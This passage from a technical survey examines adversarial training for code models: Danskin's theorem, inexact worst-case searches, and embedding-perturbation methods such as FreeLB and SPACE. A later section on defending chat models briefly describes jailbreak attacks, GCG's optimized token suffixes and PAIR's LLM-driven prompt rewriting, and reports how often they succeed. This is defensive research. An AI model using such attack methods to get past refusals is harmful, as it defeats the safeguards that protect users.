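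Image searches are not exact either. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* ran an automatically tuned version of PGD on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 images from a subset of ImageNet. The search usually reached its default step limit before finding its highest loss. The paper warns that an update based on a substantially suboptimal image can be misleading. How misleading it can be depends on whether the worst inputs tie, nearly tie, or are missed by the search altogether.

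### Two renamings that tie

In this made-up example of a tie, a model has two weights, and two renamed versions of a function share the highest loss. One renames a variable to `count`, and its loss has the weight gradient $(1, 0)$. The other renames it to `flag`, and its loss has the weight gradient $(-2, 1)$. The table shows how fast each loss changes when the weights move a small step against a given vector.

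| Step against | Loss with `count` | Loss with `flag` | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$, the gradient for `count` | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| $(-2, 1)$, the gradient for `flag` | +2 | −5 | +2 |
| $(-0.5, 0.5)$, their average | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| $(0.1, 0.3)$, the shortest weighted average | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Training on either program alone raises the robust loss. Training on both with equal weight raises it too, although the average of the two losses falls. The weighted averages of the two gradients form the line segment between them, which is their convex hull. The point on this segment closest to the origin is

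$$0.7\,(1,0)+0.3\,(-2,1)=(0.1,\,0.3)$$

and a step against it lowers both losses at the same rate.

Ordinary adversarial training can reach the same result without combining gradients. Suppose the losses change at constant rates, the learning rate is 0.1, and the search always returns the program with the higher loss, starting with `count`. Over ten updates, it picks `count` seven times and `flag` three times. The robust loss is sometimes 0.2 above its starting value during these updates, but after the tenth, both losses are 0.1 lower and tie again. The proportions 0.7 and 0.3 arise because each update raises the loss on the other program until the search switches to it. This works only if the search keeps finding the program with the higher current loss.

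Some exact ties are harmless. If two programs differ only after the point where the model cuts off its input, they have the same loss and gradient at all weights, so the search can return either one.

### Near-ties and the length of the step

When one program is worst by a small margin, the gradient on it is a descent direction, but possibly only for a very short step. In another made-up case with one weight, program A has a loss of 1.00 and a slope of 1, while program B has a loss of 0.98 and a slope of −3. The search correctly returns A. With learning rate η, the losses after the update are

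$$1.00-\eta\quad\text{for A},\qquad 0.98+3\eta\quad\text{for B}$$

As the learning rate $\eta$ increases, the robust loss falls until the two losses are equal at $\eta=0.005$, where it is 0.995. It then rises, exceeding its original value of 1.00 when $\eta$ is above about 0.0067. At $\eta=0.1$, it would be 1.28.

The same calculation works with many weights. If program B's loss is lower by $\Delta$ and its gradient $g_B$ has a negative inner product with program A's gradient $g_A$, then an update on A makes things worse overall when, to a first approximation,

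$$\eta>\frac{\Delta}{|g_A\cdot g_B|}$$

März gives an example in which the margin can be as small as one likes. The weight is $r$, the adversary chooses $u$ between −1 and 1, and the loss is

$$\frac{(r-u)^2+\tau u}{2}$$

for some small positive $\tau$. At $r=0$ the worst choice is $u=1$, and its loss exceeds that of $u=-1$ by exactly $\tau$. The slopes in the weight are −1 at $u=1$ and +1 at $u=-1$. A search that is wrong by only $\tau$ can therefore return a slope with the wrong sign. März concludes that the theorem's guarantee requires solving the inner problem exactly.

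How common near-ties are for code depends on how the losses thin out near the top, not only on the size of the set. If $10^{16}$ renamings have losses spread evenly between 0 and 10, the expected gap between the two highest is about $10^{-15}$. If the losses instead follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the expected gap is 1, however many renamings there are. Researchers would therefore need to measure how often near-ties occur. They should also compare the gradients, since two renamings with nearly equal losses cause no trouble if their gradients agree.

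### When the search misses the worst program

Suppose the search finds the version with `count`, which now has a loss of 1.2, and misses the version with `flag`, which has a loss of 2.0. Their gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(-2,1)$, as before. An update with learning rate 0.1 lowers the loss on `count` to 1.1 and raises the loss on `flag` to 2.2. Someone monitoring training would see the loss fall although the robust loss has risen, and nothing would correct this as long as the search kept missing `flag`.

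Missing the worst program does no harm when its gradient and the gradient of the program found have a positive inner product, because a small gradient step that lowers the loss on one then also lowers it on the other. März measured this agreement for images, using networks trained on ImageNet. The measurements compared the weight gradient at the result of a 16-step attack, the best available approximation to the worst image, with the weight gradient at other versions of the same image. The table shows the median angles between these gradients for a pixel limit of 3 on a scale from 0 to 255.

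| Training of the network | Unedited image | One-step attack | Eight-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9° | 76.8° | 52.1° |
| Adversarial, multi-step PGD | 21.8° | 8.4° | 2.7° |
| Adversarial, one step from a random start | 20.0° | 5.5° | 1.6° |

An angle below 90° means the two gradients have a positive inner product. In the adversarially trained networks, the one-step attack gives almost the same gradient direction as the 16-step attack, so an inexact search does little harm. In the ordinary network, the angle is 76.8°. If the two gradients have equal length, a step against the weaker attack's gradient lowers the loss on the stronger attack's image at about 23% of the rate at which it lowers the loss on the weaker attack's image. When März doubled the pixel limit, this angle grew to 83.1°.

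These results help explain why adversarial training works on images despite inexact searches. But they come from fully trained networks, so the close agreement between gradients may be a result of successful training rather than a condition for it. März suggests using more attack steps early in training and fewer once the gradients agree.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, reached nearly the opposite recommendation by training networks on CIFAR-10 with different schedules. They measured how well the search had converged with the criterion

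$$c(\hat x)=\max_{x}\;(x-\hat x)\cdot\nabla_x L(\theta,\hat x,y)$$

where $\hat x$ is the image that the search returned and $x$ ranges over all allowed images. The criterion is the largest increase in loss that the gradient at $\hat x$ predicts for any allowed move, and it is 0 when the gradient predicts no increase. Late in training, better-converged images went with better robustness. Early in training, well-converged images were unnecessary and could even do harm. Replacing PGD with a one-step attack for the first 20 of 120 epochs, or passes through the data, made the final network more robust.

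Wang and colleagues' evidence is more direct because they varied the search and measured the result. It also shows a limit of any justification based on Danskin's theorem. The theorem describes the effect of one small step from the current weights, so a more exact search can improve each step and training can still end at a worse point.

In a code model, an update on one renaming of a program may do little for another, because the embedding table has a separate row for each token. This argument is an original derivation. If `flag` doesn't occur in the version with `count`, the loss on that version doesn't depend on the embedding of `flag`, so the gradient for that row is zero. An update on the `count` version can therefore help with `flag` only through the weights that both programs use. Training might lower the loss on `count` mostly by adjusting the embedding of `count`, without making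 the model less sensitive to names. Pixels have no parameters of their own, so März's angles don't carry over to code. Researchers could measure the corresponding angles by comparing the gradients of several high-loss renamings of one function in the shared weights alone.

### The argument from a smaller set

Mądry and colleagues argue that when PGD returns only a local maximum, the theorem still applies to a smaller set $S'$ around that point, chosen so that the loss over $S'$ is highest there. The update then lowers the robust loss for an adversary restricted to $S'$, which they regard as progress toward a robust model.

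The argument is valid if the local maximum is the only maximizer in $S'$, but its conclusion is weak. Every program is the worst member of the set that contains only itself, so the theorem also applies to a randomly renamed program or to the unedited one. In those cases it guarantees that a small step against the gradient lowers the loss on that program, which already follows from ordinary calculus. The theorem adds to this only to the extent that $S'$ is large.

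With images, $S'$ can at least include a region around the peak. The natural equivalent for code is the set of programs one renaming away. For a function with four variables and 10,000 possible names, a program that no single renaming can make worse is the worst of

$$4\times 9{,}999+1=39{,}997$$

programs. That is a tiny part of the $10^{16}$ in the full set, and confirming it would require evaluating all 39,996 neighbours. The smaller set also changes from one update to the next. Each update may lower the maximum over its own $S'$, but no single robust loss has to fall over the whole sequence.

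The argument is much stronger when the list of candidates is fixed. Suppose a researcher chooses 50 renamings of each function before training and evaluates all of them at every update. The search over the list is then exact, and Danskin's theorem applies fully to the highest loss on the list. The result covers only those 50 renamings, but because they stay the same throughout training, every update uses the same objective.

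If the search draws a new random list for each update, the objective becomes the expected highest loss on a random list, which is different but still well-defined. This is another original derivation. Danskin's formula applies to each list, and averaging over lists gives the gradient of the expected value wherever ties for the highest loss don't interfere. With one program per list, the objective is the average loss over random edits, as in data augmentation. Longer lists bring it closer to the robust loss, but rare programs have little influence. If one program in a thousand has a loss of 5 and the others have a loss of 1, the expected highest loss on a list of 20 is only about 1.08.

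If a shortlist depends on the weights, such as one made up of the names with the highest gradient estimates, its highest loss can jump, because a tiny change in the weights can replace a name with a loss of 1.1 by one with a loss of 1.6. The true robust loss over a finite set never jumps when the individual losses are continuous. Near such a switch, the gradient on the selected program does not reflect the jump.

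Candidates can also be too weak because they come from separate searches. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* trained image classifiers against attacks under three kinds of limit on pixel changes. One strategy ran a separate PGD search for each kind and trained on the worst of the three results, which would be the exact maximizer if each search were exact. A second strategy trained on all three results. The paper's own method ran a single search that compared the three kinds at every step. Classifiers trained with this method reached 47.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of all three kinds, compared with at most 40.6% for the simpler strategies. A code attack that searches each transformation separately and keeps the worst result resembles the first strategy.

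### An error bound for images

For images, under a strong assumption, a nearly exact search guarantees a nearly correct gradient. Wang and colleagues give such a bound for losses that are strongly concave in the image. This means that the loss curves downward in every direction at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $\mu$, so it has a single highest point $x^*$ in the perturbation set. If the search stops at an image $\hat x$ where their criterion is at most $\delta$, then

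$$\mu\,\|x^*-\hat x\|^2\;\le\;(x^*-\hat x)\cdot\big(\nabla_x L(\hat x)-\nabla_x L(x^*)\big)\;\le\;(x^*-\hat x)\cdot\nabla_x L(\hat x)\;\le\;\delta$$

The left inequality is a consequence of strong concavity. The middle one holds because the gradient at $x^*$ can't predict an increase for any allowed move. The right one is the definition of the criterion. The search result is therefore within $\sqrt{\delta/\mu}$ of the true maximizer. If the weight gradient changes by at most $C$ per unit of distance between images, then

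$$\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\hat x)-\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x^*)\|\;\le\;C\sqrt{\delta/\mu}$$

When this error is smaller than the length of the computed gradient, the computed gradient has a positive inner product with the true one, so a small step against it lowers the robust loss.

The earlier example $L(\theta,z)=\theta z-z^2/2$, with $z$ between −1 and 1, illustrates the bound. Here $\mu=C=1$. At $\theta=0.5$ the worst choice is $z=0.5$. Suppose the search stops at $z=0.4$, where the slope in $z$ is 0.1. The largest allowed move is 0.6, to $z=1$, so the criterion is 0.06 and the bound on the gradient error is $\sqrt{0.06}\approx 0.245$. The actual error is 0.1. The computed gradient is 0.4, which exceeds the bound, so descent is guaranteed.

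Strong concavity is an unrealistic assumption over the whole perturbation set of an image classifier, because a strongly concave loss has only one peak and Mądry and colleagues found many. The assumption is more plausible near a single peak, but the bound then measures the search result only against that peak, not against any higher one elsewhere.

No bound of this kind follows for unrelated tokens. The argument for images relies on a nearly converged search being close to the maximizer and on nearby images having similar weight gradients. The first condition does not hold in general for names, because two names can have almost the same loss without being close in any useful sense. There are also no programs between them, so the loss cannot be concave along a path from one to the other.

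A simple construction, again an original derivation, shows that no cleverer argument could extract a bound from the theorem's premises alone. Let two programs have the losses

$$L(\theta,A)=1+a\cdot\theta,\qquad L(\theta,B)=1-\delta+b\cdot\theta$$

near $\theta=0$, where $a$ and $b$ are any two vectors. Both losses are smooth in the weights and the set is finite, so the premises hold. At $\theta=0$, program B is within $\delta$ of the maximum, but its gradient $b$ can differ from $a$ by any amount, even if $\delta$ is a billionth.

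The convergence criterion's counterpart for tokens is the largest gain that the gradient predicts for any permitted swap. But a predicted gain of zero doesn't show that the search has finished, because swapping tokens is too large a move for the gradient to predict reliably. In the earlier example where a move to $e$ changed the loss by $e+e^2$, the predicted gain for the most damaging token was negative.

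A weaker guarantee survives if the loss is convex in the weights, as it is for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on token counts. Suppose the search returns a program whose loss is within $\delta$ of the maximum, and let $\hat g$ be its weight gradient. Then for all other weights $\theta'$,

$$\phi(\theta')\;\ge\;\phi(\theta)-\delta+\hat g\cdot(\theta'-\theta)$$

Short enough steps against $\hat g$ bring the weights closer to the best ones as long as the robust loss is more than $\delta$ above its minimum. This doesn't depend on a distance between programs, so it holds for code as well as for images. However, code language models are neural networks, so they generally don't meet the convexity condition.

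### Danskin's Descent Direction on text

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues proposed Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi) for cases where several inputs tie for the highest loss. It uses gradients only with respect to the model's weights, so in principle it suits discrete inputs. When Raina and colleagues tried it on text, most of the apparent gain came from the model's overconfidence, which they traced to DDi's division of the gradient by its length.

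They also trained a PGD model with the division but without the combination, which allows a more direct test of whether combining several gradients helps. Before they corrected for overconfidence, this model classified 58.0% of film reviews correctly under the TextFooler attack, compared with 56.5% for DDi. After the correction, DDi was ahead by 0.6 points under TextFooler and behind by 1.9 to 2.9 points under the other three attacks. Some of these differences are no larger than the variation between training runs, so the results don't show that combining gradients does harm, but they also give no sign that it helped.

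One possible reason is how the method handles batches. As Raina and colleagues describe it, each of the $M$ searches produces one perturbed version of every review in the batch. The method averages the gradients over the batch for each search, then looks for the shortest weighted average of the $M$ results. But the worst versions of different reviews may come from different searches, and the method never computes the gradient for such a mixed batch.

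In a made-up example with one weight and two reviews, each review has two tied perturbations. For review A, search 1 finds a slope of 2 and search 2 finds a slope of −1. For review B, the slopes are −1 and 2. The average slope is 0.5 for both searches, so DDi lowers the weight. But this raises the loss on review A through the perturbation from search 2 and on review B through the one from search 1, so the average robust loss rises at a rate of 1. Raising the weight would also increase it, so no descent direction exists. Treating each review separately would have revealed this, because 0 is a weighted average of 2 and −1.

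The experiment also didn't test DDi on a finite set, since it searched over embeddings and the results were not real texts. A version for code could search over actual programs. The inner search already evaluates many candidates, so training could keep the few with the highest losses and compute a weight gradient for each, which would require more gradient computations but no more searches. If the candidates included every maximizer for a given function, the shortest weighted average of the maximizers' gradients would give the direction of steepest descent for that function's robust loss, or would be zero if there were no descent direction.

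## Searching over embeddings instead of programs

A network computes with embeddings, so the inner search doesn't have to be over programs at all. There is a vector halfway between the embeddings of `i` and `index`, and the model can compute a loss for it even though it matches no program. Some researchers therefore let the adversary change the embeddings and leave the program alone. If $E(x)$ is the sequence of embeddings for the program $x$, the inner search becomes

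$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,E(x)+\delta,\,y)$$

The perturbation $\delta$ is a list of changes to the embeddings, and ε limits its norm. The allowed perturbed embeddings form a ball around those of the original program, and projected gradient descent (PGD) can search this ball for points with higher loss, as it does with images. Replacing a discrete set with a continuous one in this way is called a relaxation. It makes the search much easier, but almost no point in the ball corresponds to a program.

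### From film reviews to FreeLB

*Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) perturbs the word embeddings of a text classifier. Its search takes a single step of length ε in the direction of the gradient. A model could make a step of fixed length harmless by learning embeddings with very large norms, so the method rescales the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance.

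On film reviews, this training lowered the classifier's error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%. Random perturbations lowered it only to 7.20%, because in a space with many dimensions a random vector is almost at right angles to the gradient and barely changes the loss. The training also moved words with similar grammatical roles but opposite meanings further apart. "Bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good" in the ordinary model and the nineteenth after adversarial training.

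Miyato and colleagues aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary reviews. They say the method is not a defence against attackers, because a perturbed embedding doesn't correspond to any word and an attacker who submits text has no access to the embedding layer.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) had the same aim in *FreeLB* but took several gradient ascent steps. Each step needs a backward pass to get the gradient for the embeddings, and that pass also provides the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. PGD training uses only the weight gradient at the final perturbation, whereas FreeLB averages the weight gradients from all the steps and then updates the weights once. It raised the score of BERT-base, a small language model, from 78.3 to 79.4 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks.

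The search inside a small ball also seems reliable. When Zhu and colleagues limited the perturbation to 1% of the norm of the whole embedding sequence, searches from 100 random starting points ended at almost the same loss. This is better evidence of finding the maximum than any search over renamings has produced, though it isn't proof.

FreeLB was still in use in 2026. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a contest on separating logic from content, used it to train a smaller model, then left it out when training a larger one, after a penalty on inconsistent predictions had reached the same score with less computation.

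### How SPACE adapts the method to code

*Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension* (Li, Wu and Zhao, 2022) adapts FreeLB to code in a method called SPACE. It perturbs only the embeddings of identifiers, because a changed embedding for a keyword might represent a different program. All occurrences of a name share one perturbation, just as a renaming must change them all. If the tokenizer splits `maxLen` into `max` and `Len`, each piece gets its own perturbation, which SPACE reuses wherever `maxLen` occurs.

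One update on one program works like this:

```
for each identifier i: δ_i = 0
G = 0
repeat K times:
    add δ_i to every occurrence of identifier i
    run the model forward and backward
    G = G + (1/K) · gradient of the loss with respect to θ
    for each identifier i:
        g_i = gradient of the loss with respect to δ_i
        δ_i = project(δ_i + α · g_i / ‖g_i‖)
θ = θ − (learning rate) · G
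```

The projection shortens any $\delta_i$ that is longer than ε. The search starts from zero, so the first of the $K$ passes trains on the unedited program. The last perturbation comes after the last weight gradient, so the model never trains on it.

For defect detection, Li and colleagues used three steps with α = 0.0005. They give no value for ε, but it hardly matters, because each step can lengthen a name's perturbation by at most 0.0005. The three passes therefore train on perturbations of length 0, 0.0005 and at most 0.001. A CodeBERT embedding has 768 numbers, so a perturbation of length 0.001, spread evenly over one embedding, changes each number by less than 0.00004.

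### The accumulated gradient

Danskin's theorem suits this search well because the ball is compact, the loss is continuous in the embeddings, and CodeBERT's smooth activation function makes the loss differentiable. The embeddings are among the weights, so the ball's centre moves during training, but the set of allowed $\delta$ stays the same. If the worst perturbation were unique and the search found it, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at that perturbation would be the gradient of the highest loss over the ball.

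FreeLB and SPACE don't use that gradient. They use the average over all the points that the search visited on the way up, and the average can point the wrong way. Take a made-up model with one weight and one embedding coordinate, where $\delta$ ranges from −1 to 1 and the loss is

$$L(\theta,\delta)=1+\delta+(0.7-\delta)\,\theta$$

At $\theta=0$ the loss rises with $\delta$, so a search with steps of 0.5 visits 0, 0.5 and 1.

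| $\delta$ | Loss | Gradient for the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 (the maximizer) | 2.0 | −0.3 |

The average gradient is 0.2, so an update with learning rate 0.1 lowers the weight to −0.02. But the gradient at the maximizer is −0.3, so the highest loss rises from 2 to 2.006. The search was exact and there was no tie, so the increase comes entirely from the averaging.

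Zhu and colleagues describe what FreeLB approximately minimizes instead:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\;\max_{\delta\in I_t} L(\theta,\,E(x)+\delta,\,y)$$

Here $I_t$ is the part of the ball within $t$ steps of the starting point. Danskin's theorem can justify this objective if the search solves each of the $K$ maximizations exactly and ties between maximizers don't interfere, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. But the guarantee then applies to the average, which can fall while the highest loss over the full ball rises, since each $I_t$ is only part of the ball. In SPACE, $I_0$ contains only the unedited program, so a third of the objective is the ordinary loss.

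### Results on defect detection

Li and colleagues' defect-detection results are for Devign, the vulnerability dataset on which Hort and colleagues checked code transformations. Li and colleagues call the dataset Defects4J, the name of a well-known collection of Java bugs, but their appendix describes C functions from the Linux kernel, QEMU, Wireshark and FFmpeg, and cites the paper that introduced Devign.

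The table gives accuracy on unedited functions for CodeBERT and for GraphCodeBERT, a related model that also takes the data flow between variables as input. The last column gives the share of functions GraphCodeBERT had classified correctly that the ALERT renaming attack, using its genetic search, made GraphCodeBERT misclassify.

| Training | CodeBERT accuracy (%) | GraphCodeBERT accuracy (%) | ALERT success (%) |
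|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.08 | 64.06 | 76.95 |
| Augmentation with transformed programs | 63.25 | 63.47 | 75.91 |
| Random perturbation of all tokens | 64.02 | 64.41 | 74.75 |
| Adversarial perturbation of all tokens | 64.85 | 64.45 | 73.53 |
| Random perturbation in SPACE's form | 64.57 | 65.08 | 69.54 |
| SPACE | 66.01 | 66.12 | 65.89 |

SPACE had the highest accuracy and the lowest attack success. Adversarial training on images usually lowers accuracy on unedited inputs, so an improvement in both is notable. But GraphCodeBERT remained fragile, classifying about 23% of all functions correctly under ALERT, compared with 15% after ordinary training. These figures are accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that failed.

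Applying the same random perturbation to every occurrence of an identifier accounts for 2.49 of the 3.93 points that CodeBERT gained, about half of GraphCodeBERT's gain, and two thirds of the drop in ALERT's success. Against ALERT, it worked better than gradient-based perturbation of all tokens. Restricting the perturbation to identifiers and sharing it among their occurrences therefore seems to matter at least as much as following the gradient.

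SPACE's accuracy advantage over random perturbations is also uncertain. For CodeBERT it is 1.44 points, or about 39 of the 2,700 test functions. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points from the choice of test functions alone, and Li and colleagues trained each model only once. The evidence that the gradient helps is stronger for robustness. Random perturbations lowered the MHM attack's success rate from 55.17% to 50.27%, and SPACE lowered it to 44.32%.

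It is surprising that random perturbations helped so much, because in 768 dimensions a short random vector typically changes the loss by only about 1/28 as much as a vector of the same length along the gradient. Larger random perturbations could explain the result, but so could the extra passes. Every perturbation method in the table averages three weight gradients per update, and dropout can make even unperturbed passes differ. Training with three unperturbed passes would separate these explanations, but Li and colleagues didn't include that comparison.

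A code search experiment, in which a model has to find the program that matches a description, tested whether the robustness extends to real edits other than renaming attacks. The programs were edited with a combination of transformations from Ramakrishnan and colleagues. CodeBERT's score, which is higher when the right program ranks nearer the top, was 63.8 after ordinary training, 64.7 with adversarial perturbation of all tokens and 68.3 with SPACE. The experiment had no random control.

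A later comparison by a different group also found that SPACE helps. Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, tested CodeBERT on defect detection. The ALERT attack succeeded in 46.80% of cases against the undefended model, 29.85% with SPACE, and 21.47% with RoPGen, which trains on real programs rewritten in other coding styles. RoPGen also did better than SPACE under the two other attacks, although SPACE had slightly higher accuracy on unedited code (64.23% against 63.40%). In Li and colleagues' table, however, training on transformed programs hardly helped, so whether real programs are better training material than embeddings apparently depends on which programs are used.

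### Renamings outside the ball

Zhu and colleagues call their adversary "strictly stronger" than one that edits text, because it can change embeddings in ways that no text can. That is true only if the ball also contains every edit the text adversary could make, and small balls usually don't. If all embeddings have the same length, replacing a token with one whose embedding is at right angles to the original moves the input by 1.41 embedding lengths. For a sequence of 100 tokens, the 1% limit that Zhu and colleagues used in their robustness measurements allows a total movement of only 0.1 embedding lengths.

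Even synonyms are far apart on this scale. In Miyato and colleagues' ordinary model, the nearest neighbour of "great" had a cosine distance of 0.244, which means that two embeddings of equal length would be 0.70 times that length apart. In SPACE, if a new name's embedding differed from the old name's by 0.01 in each of its 768 numbers, the two would be 0.28 apart, or 277 times the longest perturbation used in training for defect detection.

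Distance in an embedding space is a reasonable criterion for synonyms. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020), for example, defines a word's synonyms as all words within a fixed distance, after adjusting the space to separate words with opposite meanings. But renaming an identifier to any unused name preserves the program's behaviour, however far apart the two names' embeddings are.

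Some edits fall outside the ball at any radius. SPACE's perturbation has the same number of pieces as the original name, so it can't represent renaming `i` to a name that the tokenizer splits into four pieces. It also can't represent adding dead code or a try/catch statement, because these make the sequence longer.

The highest loss over the ball can therefore be above or below the true robust loss. In this made-up example, an embedding is a single number $e$, the original name is at 0, and the only allowed substitute is at 2.

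| Loss | Highest over the two names | Highest for $e$ from −0.5 to 0.5 | Highest for $e$ from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1+2e-e^2$ | 1 | 1.75 | 2 |
| $1+e^2$ | 5 | 1.25 | 5 |

The small ball overstates the robust loss in one case and understates it in the other. The interval from 0 to 2 contains both names, so its maximum can't be too low. In general, if a region $R$ of embedding space contains the embeddings of every program in $U(x)$, then

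$$\max_{z\in U(x)} L(\theta,E(z),y)\;\le\;\max_{v\in R} L(\theta,v,y)$$

If training pushes the right side below some value, the robust loss must also be below that value. But a search inside $R$ gives only a lower bound on the right side, so the loss it finds may be smaller than the robust loss.

For text, *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) uses a region that meets this condition. It is the convex hull of a word's allowed substitutes, meaning all weighted averages of their embeddings:

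$$\hat e=\sum_j w_j e_j,\qquad w_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_j=1$$

Each real substitute has one weight equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The search adjusts the weights $w_j$ by gradient, and the model trains on the resulting mixture, which usually matches no real word. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) also trains on points in such a hull, but draws them at random instead of searching for the worst one.

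Searching over the weights also helps with Danskin's theorem, which requires a fixed search set. The hull changes whenever training changes the embeddings, but the set of allowed weights $w_j$ never changes, so the theorem applies if the loss is a function of those weights.

For code, all occurrences of a variable would have to share one set of weights. The hull would then contain every renaming to a name with the same number of pieces. But with 10,000 allowed names, the hull would cover a large part of the embedding space, and its highest loss could be far above the loss on any real program.

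### How a small ball can still help

SPACE made renaming attacks less successful although the new names lie far outside the region it trained on. One possible explanation, which is an original derivation, starts from the fact that a smooth loss is almost linear in a very small ball. The highest loss there is approximately

$$L+\epsilon\,\|g\|$$

where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the perturbation. Training on the worst point in the ball therefore tends to shorten $g$. HotFlip's estimate for swapping one token for another, $g\cdot(e_b-e_a)$, is at most $\|g\|\,\|e_b-e_a\|$. A shorter gradient lowers this limit for every substitute, including distant ones.

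This would also explain why sharing the perturbation helps. With a shared perturbation, $g$ is the sum of the gradients at all occurrences of a name, and the estimate for a renaming uses the same sum. Suppose a variable occurs twice, with gradients 1 and −1. Separate perturbations can raise the loss by moving the two embeddings in opposite directions, but a renaming moves both the same way. Adversarially perturbing all tokens trains the model to resist changes that no renaming could produce, whereas SPACE concentrates on changes that a renaming could make.

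This explanation is limited because HotFlip's estimate can be badly wrong when the new name's embedding is far from the original's. A model may have a near-zero gradient at the original name and still fail on a distant name.

### Continuous training of large language models

Since 2024, researchers have used embedding perturbation mainly to protect chat models from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get harmful answers that the model should refuse. Searching for such prompts token by token is very slow. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) replaced that search with ten gradient steps on the embeddings, a method known as continuous adversarial training (CAT). The trained models resisted attacks made of real text much better on average, but PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the prompt, still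 often succeeded against two of them. In a control experiment with one model and a variant of the method, the same fine-tuning without the attack did not make the model more robust.

Xhonneux and colleagues also used small balls, with a radius of 0.05 to 0.1 times the average length of a token embedding. A substitute of average length would need a cosine similarity of at least 0.995 to the original token to fall inside. They report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under GCG, an attack that appends a string of optimized tokens to the prompt. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation is based on only four data points.

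Danskin's theorem doesn't directly cover this method because the adversary and the weight update use different losses. The adversary makes a harmful answer more probable, while the weight update also raises the probability of a safe answer.

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) say it is unknown why embedding perturbations protect against real prompts, and offer a first theory. They study simplified transformers that learn linear regression from examples in the prompt, and prove an upper bound on the error under attack that falls as the radius of the ball grows. But the inputs in their model are real vectors, so every point between two inputs is also a valid input. The theory therefore leaves out the gap between tokens, which is the main difficulty for code.

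*MixAT* (2025) deals with that gap by paraphrasing a harmful request and then perturbing the embeddings of the paraphrase. The search region therefore consists of many small balls, each centred on a real prompt. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests for which attacks on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, succeeded. The last column counts a request if any of the tested attacks worked.

| Training | Paraphrase attack | GCG | Any attack |
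|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| Embeddings only (CAT) | 25.0 | 12.5 | 67.5 |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5 | 55.0 | 77.5 |
| Both, in separate batches | 2.5 | 10.0 | 22.5 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 |

Training on embeddings protected better against GCG than training on paraphrases did, but worse against paraphrases. Only the combinations protected well against both. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests a test set of 40 requests, so the last two rows may differ by only three requests.

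*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the same continuous attack but gives more weight to the examples that remain difficult. Like the other work on chat models, it concerns harmful requests, and none of these experiments tests whether a code model answers correctly on an edited program. Han and colleagues' comparison evaluates SPACE, from 2022, but not the newer methods. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* still names training on transformed programs as the primary defence for code.

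A version of MixAT for code would first rename a function's variables and then perturb the embeddings of the new names. The balls it searches would be centred on real programs far from the original, including programs with longer names, which SPACE can't reach. Most points in these balls would still match no program.

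## How often the worst-case programs are recomputed, and at what cost

Danskin's theorem gives the gradient of the robust loss in terms of the worst program for the current weights. Every update changes the weights, so a training loop that relies on the theorem needs a new search before every update, which takes a lot of computation for code. Practitioners reduce this computation by preparing part of the search in advance, attacking the model only in some epochs, or attacking it once and reusing the results. A reused program may no longer be the worst one, because another program in the perturbation set can have a higher loss after the weights change.

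### Training on a stale program

The one-weight model from earlier has a loss of $(\theta-1)^2$ on the original program and $(\theta+1)^2$ on a renamed version. The weight starts at 0.5, where the renamed version has the higher loss, so the robust loss is 2.25. The learning rate is 0.1.

| When the search runs | What the weight does | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before every update | Stays between −0.2 and 0.2 after the first update | At most 1.44 |
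| Before every fifth update | Swings between about −0.5 and 0.5 | About 2.27 at each new search |
| Once, before training | Approaches −1 | Approaches 4 |

If the search runs only once, every update trains on the renamed version. The loss on that version falls toward 0, so the training curve looks good, but the loss on the original program rises from 0.25 toward 4.

Adding the original program to every update, with equal weight, solves the problem in this example. The average of the two losses is lowest at $\theta=0$, where the robust loss also reaches its minimum of 1. But the perturbation set here contains only these two programs. In a realistic set, a third program can become the worst case without ever appearing in training.

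A simple bound, which is an original derivation, shows how long a stored program is sure to remain the worst. Suppose that at weights $\theta_0$ its loss is at least $\Delta$ above that of every other program, and that moving the weights a distance $d$ changes the loss on any program by at most $Gd$. After such a move, the loss on the stored program is at least $\phi(\theta_0)-Gd$, and the loss on any other is at most $\phi(\theta_0)-\Delta+Gd$. The stored program is therefore still the maximizer if

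$$d<\frac{\Delta}{2G}$$

With $\Delta=0.1$, $G=10$ and updates of length 0.001, this bound covers four updates, while an epoch over 150,000 functions in batches of 32 has 4,688. The bound is pessimistic because the updates rarely all reduce the stored program's lead, but training on that program lowers its loss, which tends to reduce the lead. The stored program's loss stays within $2Gd$ of the maximum, but the gradient of a program with nearly the highest loss can still point the wrong way.

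### Preparing programs with holes

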